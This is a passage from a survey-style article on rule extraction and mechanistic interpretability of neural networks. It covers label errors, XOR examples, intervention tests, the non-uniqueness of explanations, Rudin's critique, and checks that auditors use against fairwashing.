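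Other methods build transformers whose rules can be read directly. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines Transformer Programs, in which training gradually forces every component to make discrete choices until the whole model can be converted into Python code. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses a genetic search to find a formula for each small part of a similar model, then substitutes the formulas into one another from the output back to the input. Both methods depend on a special architecture, so neither can explain a language model already in use.

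| Method | How it obtains rules | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT | A rule learner uses the network's features | The step from the last features to the class |
| Prophecy | Surrogate tree, with an optional solver check | The layers after a chosen layer, for one property |
| Friedman and colleagues | Search through pairs ranked by weights or effect | One feature of one attention head |
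| J-Miner | Surrogate on ranked features | All decisions on one task |
| MechaRule | Search for units, then a rule learner | When one unit affects the answer |
| Hayes and colleagues | Search through generated programs | Where one attention head looks |
| Transformer Programs | Read off | The whole of a specially built model |

### When the label is wrong

A rule can describe a feature's role correctly and still mislead readers, who see only the feature's label. For example, with the automatic labels, NeSyViT's rules for ten kinds of room classify a picture as a home office if it contains a "bed", and as a waiting room if it contains a second kind of "bed" and no "bathtub". The rules make more sense with the original unit numbers. If unit 14 is on and unit 83 is off, the rules classify the picture as a bedroom. If both are on and no earlier rule applies, they classify it as a home office.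 The labelling program called both units "bed", although at least one of them must respond to something else.

Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some labels are misleading. In their example with three rooms, one unit consistently responds to beds, while the other two respond to mixtures of things. The original NeSyFOLD study checked its labels by hand, but leniently. A label passed if any object it named was visible in the area where the filter responded, so longer labels passed more often. The check also covered only images that the rules classified correctly.

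Labels for language models have similar problems. *NeuronScope* (2026) compares two labelling methods on the same units of Llama-3.1-8B. For one unit, the first method lists words like "series", "combo" and "succession", as well as conjunctions, while the other lists only "succession". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a method that describes each unit by the token sequences that activate it. These descriptions predicted activations well in early layers, but precision and recall gradually fell in later ones. Gao and colleagues warn that the words in J-Miner's rules name internal events and don't have their ordinary meanings. For example, "not amazing" in one rule means only that the method did not detect "amazing" in the model's internal state.

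Researchers usually reply that they can test labels separately from rules, and two kinds of test are common. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a language model receives only the label and a set of texts, and has to pick out the texts that activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write new texts from the label, then checks whether they activate the feature.

The tests catch different mistakes. The second test can catch a label that is too broad. If a unit responds only to the town name "Rolla" but is labeled "names of towns", most texts written from that label will fail to activate it. The first test might miss this error if none of the inactive texts mention towns. If the label is too narrow, such as "succession" for a unit that also responds to "combo", the second test will miss the error because texts written from the label will activate the unit. The first test will catch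 it if the examples include "combo".

A good average score for labels does not show that the few labels in a particular rule are accurate enough. A more direct test is to apply the rule as a reader would. For "home office if bed", someone would look for beds in a set of photographs, predict each photograph's class from the words of the rules alone, and compare the predictions with the network's. The annotated photographs that NeSyFOLD uses for labelling would make this test easy, but its published fidelity figures use the filters' activations, so they don't reflect labelling errors.

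## What extracted rules reveal about a network's decision logic

A rule set can support two claims about a network. The weaker is that the network's outputs follow the rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its answers. The stronger is that the network computes those outputs through internal steps that correspond to the rules. High fidelity supports only the weaker claim, and so does a proof that every rule is valid.

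### Two networks with the same rules

Exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x1 and x2, is true. A network of threshold units can compute it in at least two ways. The OR-NAND network has one hidden unit that fires when at least one input is true (OR) and another that fires unless both are true (NAND). Its output unit fires only if both hidden units are on. In the one-sided network, one hidden unit fires for "x1 and not x2", the other fires for "x2 and not x1", and the output unit fires if either is on.

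| x1 | x2 | OR | NAND | x1 and not x2 | x2 and not x1 | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A whole-network search finds the same two rules for both networks, "x1 and not x2" and "x2 and not x1". The unit-level rules differ between the networks, but substitution reduces them to the same two rules. In the OR-NAND network, substitution pairs "x1" or "x2" from the OR unit with "not x1" or "not x2" from the NAND unit. Two of the four pairs are contradictions, and the other two are the rules of the one-sided network.

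The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a network. Switching off the first hidden unit makes the OR-NAND network output 0 on every input, while the one-sided network still outputs 1 when only x2 is true.

### Different rules for the same outputs

Even a perfect description of the outputs may not be unique. Suppose a network outputs 1 unless x1, x2 and x3 are all equal. Each of these rule sets describes it exactly:

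- x1 and not x2; x2 and not x3; x3 and not x1;
- x2 and not x1; x3 and not x2; x1 and not x3.

All six rules are valid and maximally general, yet the two sets have no rule in common. When x1 and x3 are true and x2 is false, the rule that applies is "x1 and not x2" in one set and "x3 and not x2" in the other. Both rules correctly explain the output of 1, but only "not x2" is necessary, since changing x1 or x3 alone leaves the output at 1.

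A single threshold unit with true-or-false inputs doesn't have this problem. Each of its maximally general rules covers a case that no other such rule covers, in which the rule's own conditions hold and every other input has the value least favourable to the conclusion. An exact set of maximally general rules must therefore include all of them, as it does for Craven's five-input unit. The ambiguity arises only with hidden units. An extractor can avoid an arbitrary choice by listing every maximally general rule, which gives six rules instead of three in the example with x1, x2 and x3.

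### What unit-level rules add

Unit-level rules can distinguish the two XOR networks. If every hidden unit is either on or off and the rules for each unit are exact, the rules describe how the network computes at the level of its units. Most trained networks don't meet these conditions.

Graded activations are one obstacle. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 0.9 when both are true. It computes OR with a cut-off of 0.2 and AND with a cut-off of 0.6. Later units receive the activation itself, so they may use both distinctions. In one example from *xDNN(ASP)*, the rules have two conditions for the same unit, one for activations up to 0.22 and another for activations above 0.75.

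*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* measures how closely a logical formula matches the network unit it translates. If the formula differs from the unit by an average of d over a grid of test values, their similarity is e^(−d), so an average error of 0.05 gives a similarity of about 0.95. Even the closest formula may describe the unit poorly.

Distributed representations also make rules hard to interpret, because a condition like "h7 is on" can mean different things for different inputs. Even when the meaning is clear, finding information in a layer doesn't show that the network uses it, as Sawant and Krejčí warn. For example, a hidden unit could track a patient's age perfectly and have no effect on the diagnosis.

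### Testing a mechanism by intervention

An intervention changes a hidden activation while the network runs. If the rules describe the mechanism, they should predict the effect on the output. Interventions can distinguish the two XOR networks, which tests that only vary the inputs cannot do. Suppose x1 and x2 are both true, and we switch on the first hidden unit of each network. In the OR-NAND network this unit is already on, so the output stays at 0. In the one-sided network the output changes to 1.

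Researchers often use interchange interventions, which replace a unit's activation with its activation from a run on another input, so that the unit only takes values it can really have. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) stresses that any claim based on this measure is relative to a particular matching between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network.

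The choice of matching can decide the result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes "x1 and x2" with two hidden units:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The output is 1 if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. Judging by the weights, h1 seems to represent x1 and h2 seems to represent x2. To test this, we can run the network with only x2 true and copy h1 from a run in which both inputs are true. If h1 represented x1, the output would change to 1. Instead, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output stays at 0.

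The network keeps the two inputs distinct, but spreads each across both hidden units. Rotating the pair (h1, h2) back by 20° recovers x1 and x2 exactly, and copying the recovered x1 does change the output to 1. Testing one unit at a time would therefore have led to wrongly rejecting the rule "if x1 and x2, then 1" as a description of the mechanism.

Geiger and colleagues developed a method that learns such rotations and applied it to two larger networks. One takes four items and outputs "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The hypothesis that it first computes whether each pair matches passed every intervention test.

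The other network was a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. Geiger and colleagues hypothesized that it represents whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". This hypothesis also passed every test. But they could split the supposed representation of the relation into representations of the two words, which means that this part of the network stored only which words they were. The perfect score was therefore compatible with a much less interesting mechanism than the one they had proposed. They could not split the first network's representations of equality this way.

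Rules can also describe a network's mechanism for only some inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tested rules of natural logic, which determine whether one sentence follows from another by comparing their parts. For two types of language model, the researchers looked for the largest set of examples on which interventions had the effects the rules predicted.

Sovrano and colleagues used interventions to test extracted rules directly. For arithmetic, they found 485 influential units in three language models. Rules for 241 of these units predicted well when disabling the unit would change the answer on held-out cases. In the largest model, 114 units had rules that passed this test, but only 41 had rules that passed when the researchers fitted and scored them on all cases. The held-out cases may have been unusually easy.

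The method starts with rules about when the model answers correctly and uses them to search for influential units. As a control, the researchers started with deliberately mismatched rules, and the number of units with good final rules fell from 399 to 124 across all tasks. The rules for these 124 units may still be true, because the researchers learned them from real interventions. The control shows that suitable starting rules help find units whose effects a rule can predict. Even a good final rule only describes when a unit matters and doesn't explain what the unit computes.

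### The same task, two algorithms

Networks trained on the same task can learn different mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add numbers modulo 59, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Both of their main example networks arrange the 59 numbers around a circle.

The "Clock" network adds the angles of the two numbers, the way we work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. The "Pizza" network takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds the slice of the circle that contains it. If the numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, this point is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The Pizza network, unlike the Clock network, should therefore have trouble with such pairs.

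Each network used several circles, which hid this weakness. When the researchers reduced each network to a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. A formula for the Pizza algorithm explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This is strong evidence because the algorithms led to different predictions and several independent tests gave the same result.

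Whether these count as one mechanism or two depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. According to Sawant and Krejčí, a basic premise of the field is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. The modular addition results suggest that this may be true of the general strategy but not of the details. Unit-level rules describe those details, so rules extracted from one network may not apply to a retrained copy.

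### How much a passed test proves

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one mechanism in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched exhaustively for explanations and found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each subnetwork had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, because a graded activation can often be divided into true and false at several cut-offs.

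The researchers checked these interpretations against the network's activations, without interventions. But interventions didn't single out one interpretation either, since two rival algorithms both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways of matching their steps to the network.

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, with the median number of logic-gate explanations rising from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, possibly because this leaves less spare capacity. A tiny network with one simple task may therefore exaggerate the problem. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect subnetworks in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

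The result also depends on how freely researchers can translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any translation is allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a grammatical task that they could not perform. In such cases, the translation itself performs the computation that the algorithm is supposed to explain.

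A rotation is far more restricted, so the result for Geiger's equality network is more informative. But features that a network encodes non-linearly may need a more flexible translation, and nobody has a principled rule for how flexible it should be. Repeating the test on an untrained network with the same kind of translation is a sensible precaution, because the test is too easy if the untrained network also passes.

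The choice of interventions also matters. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that replacing each hidden variable with a probability of 10% tests a different claim from replacing it with a probability of 50%. A score should therefore come with a description of the inputs and interventions, and with a margin of error. By Asiaee's simplest formula, 1,000 independent tests have a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a measured score of 97% shows only that the true score is at least about 93%. If researchers check the score after every test and stop when they like it, the margin must be 9.5 points. More refined formulas needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

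Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique, or whether it is enough that it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Accepting an explanation that isn't unique is reasonable for an engineer who wants to switch off one behaviour and can check the effect. It is less reassuring for an auditor who wants to know whether a network represents a person's ethnicity at an intermediate step, because a rival explanation might pass the same tests and give the opposite answer.

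### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on such explanations when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the network on every input could replace it, so if the network is still needed, the explanation must be wrong on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the network on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of those.

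Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees almost perfectly with a model may use entirely different features from the model. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A rule based on race could imitate such a model fairly well even if the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

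Rudin recommends using readable models from the start instead. When the inputs are meaningful features, these models are often as accurate as complex ones. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

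This is good advice for someone choosing a model for a table of meaningful features, but it doesn't help someone who has to examine a network already in use. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) note in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that European data protection law gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Thrun objected that extracting rules only from specially designed networks would exclude most existing ones.

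The claim that explanations must be wrong is also too strong. Lal and Mithal's exact rule lists match their networks on every input, although the lists can be too long to read. Other explanations, such as Thrun's rules for the robot arm, are exact for the inputs they cover but do not cover every input.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) illustrates this with partial rules for credit decisions. On three data sets, whenever a rule applied to a test case, the model's decision matched it. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single case, had false positive rates between 3% and 20%. The models in this experiment were readable, though. Wurm's complexity results suggest that proving such rules for a large network is much harder.

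Exact rules also answer part of the objection about features. If a network receives race as an input but race never affects its output, no maximally general rule can mention race, because the rule would remain valid without that condition. Rules fitted to a sample of real people can still mention race, because race and criminal history vary together in the sample. Exact rules still don't reveal the network's internal steps, as the XOR networks show.

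For discovery, it may not matter whether the rules are faithful to the network. Rudin accepts that black boxes can help explore data, for example by showing what accuracy is achievable. A biologist who extracts a rule about proteins can test it in the laboratory, and the result will be just as informative even if the network reached its answers some other way.

None of these replies guarantees that the rules will be short. Thrun doubted that any technique could accurately translate arbitrary networks into compact rule sets, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description". The parity function justifies this doubt for conjunctive rules, but Thrun's own method found compact rules for the MONK problems. Whether short, exact rules exist depends on what the network has learned and the forms of rule allowed.

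### What an auditor should ask for

Rules can also mislead people about a model's fairness. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a rule list can agree closely with a model while appearing considerably fairer than the model is. An auditor therefore needs more than a rule list and an average fidelity:

- **The network's own decisions for each group.** The auditor should measure differences between groups directly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews evidence that unfair models can escape detection when auditors rely on explanations alone.
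- **Fidelity for each group.** *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) examines such gaps for four explanation methods. If 90% of people belong to a group with a fidelity of 98%, the average is still 95% when the fidelity for everyone else is only 68%.
- **Other rule sets with similar fidelity.** Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that fidelity alone is not enough to expose a misleading explanation. They propose measuring how much unfairness varies among explanations with high fidelity.
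- **A second source of decisions.** A company could connect the auditor to a different model from the one it uses on customers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, recommend comparing the company's answers with independent data, which don't have to match them perfectly.

Auditors should also ask how the extractor obtained the rules, because the extraction method limits what they can conclude. If the rules' conditions refer to labelled features, the conclusions in the table also depend on the labels being right.

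| Kind of rule set | Strongest conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Rules with high accuracy but no reported fidelity | The data contain these patterns. The network may or may not use them. |
| Surrogate rules with measured fidelity | On inputs like the test inputs, the network agrees with the rules about as often as measured. |
| Individual rules that passed an exact test | The network gives the stated answer on every input that a rule covers. |
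| A complete set of exact rules over the inputs | The rules and the network always give the same answer, possibly by different steps. |
| All maximally general rules over true-or-false inputs | The same, and an input that appears in none of the rules never affects the answer. |
| Unit-level rules fitted to recorded activations | On similar inputs, the unit's activation usually falls on the predicted side of the cut-off. Later layers may not use it that way. |
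| Exact rules for every unit in a network of on-or-off units | The network computes by these rules, at the level of its units. |
| Rules that passed intervention tests | For the tested inputs, interventions and matching, the network responds as the rules predict. Other mechanisms may pass too. |
| Rules from a pruned or retrained copy | Whichever of these conclusions applies holds for the copy. The original needs its own test. |
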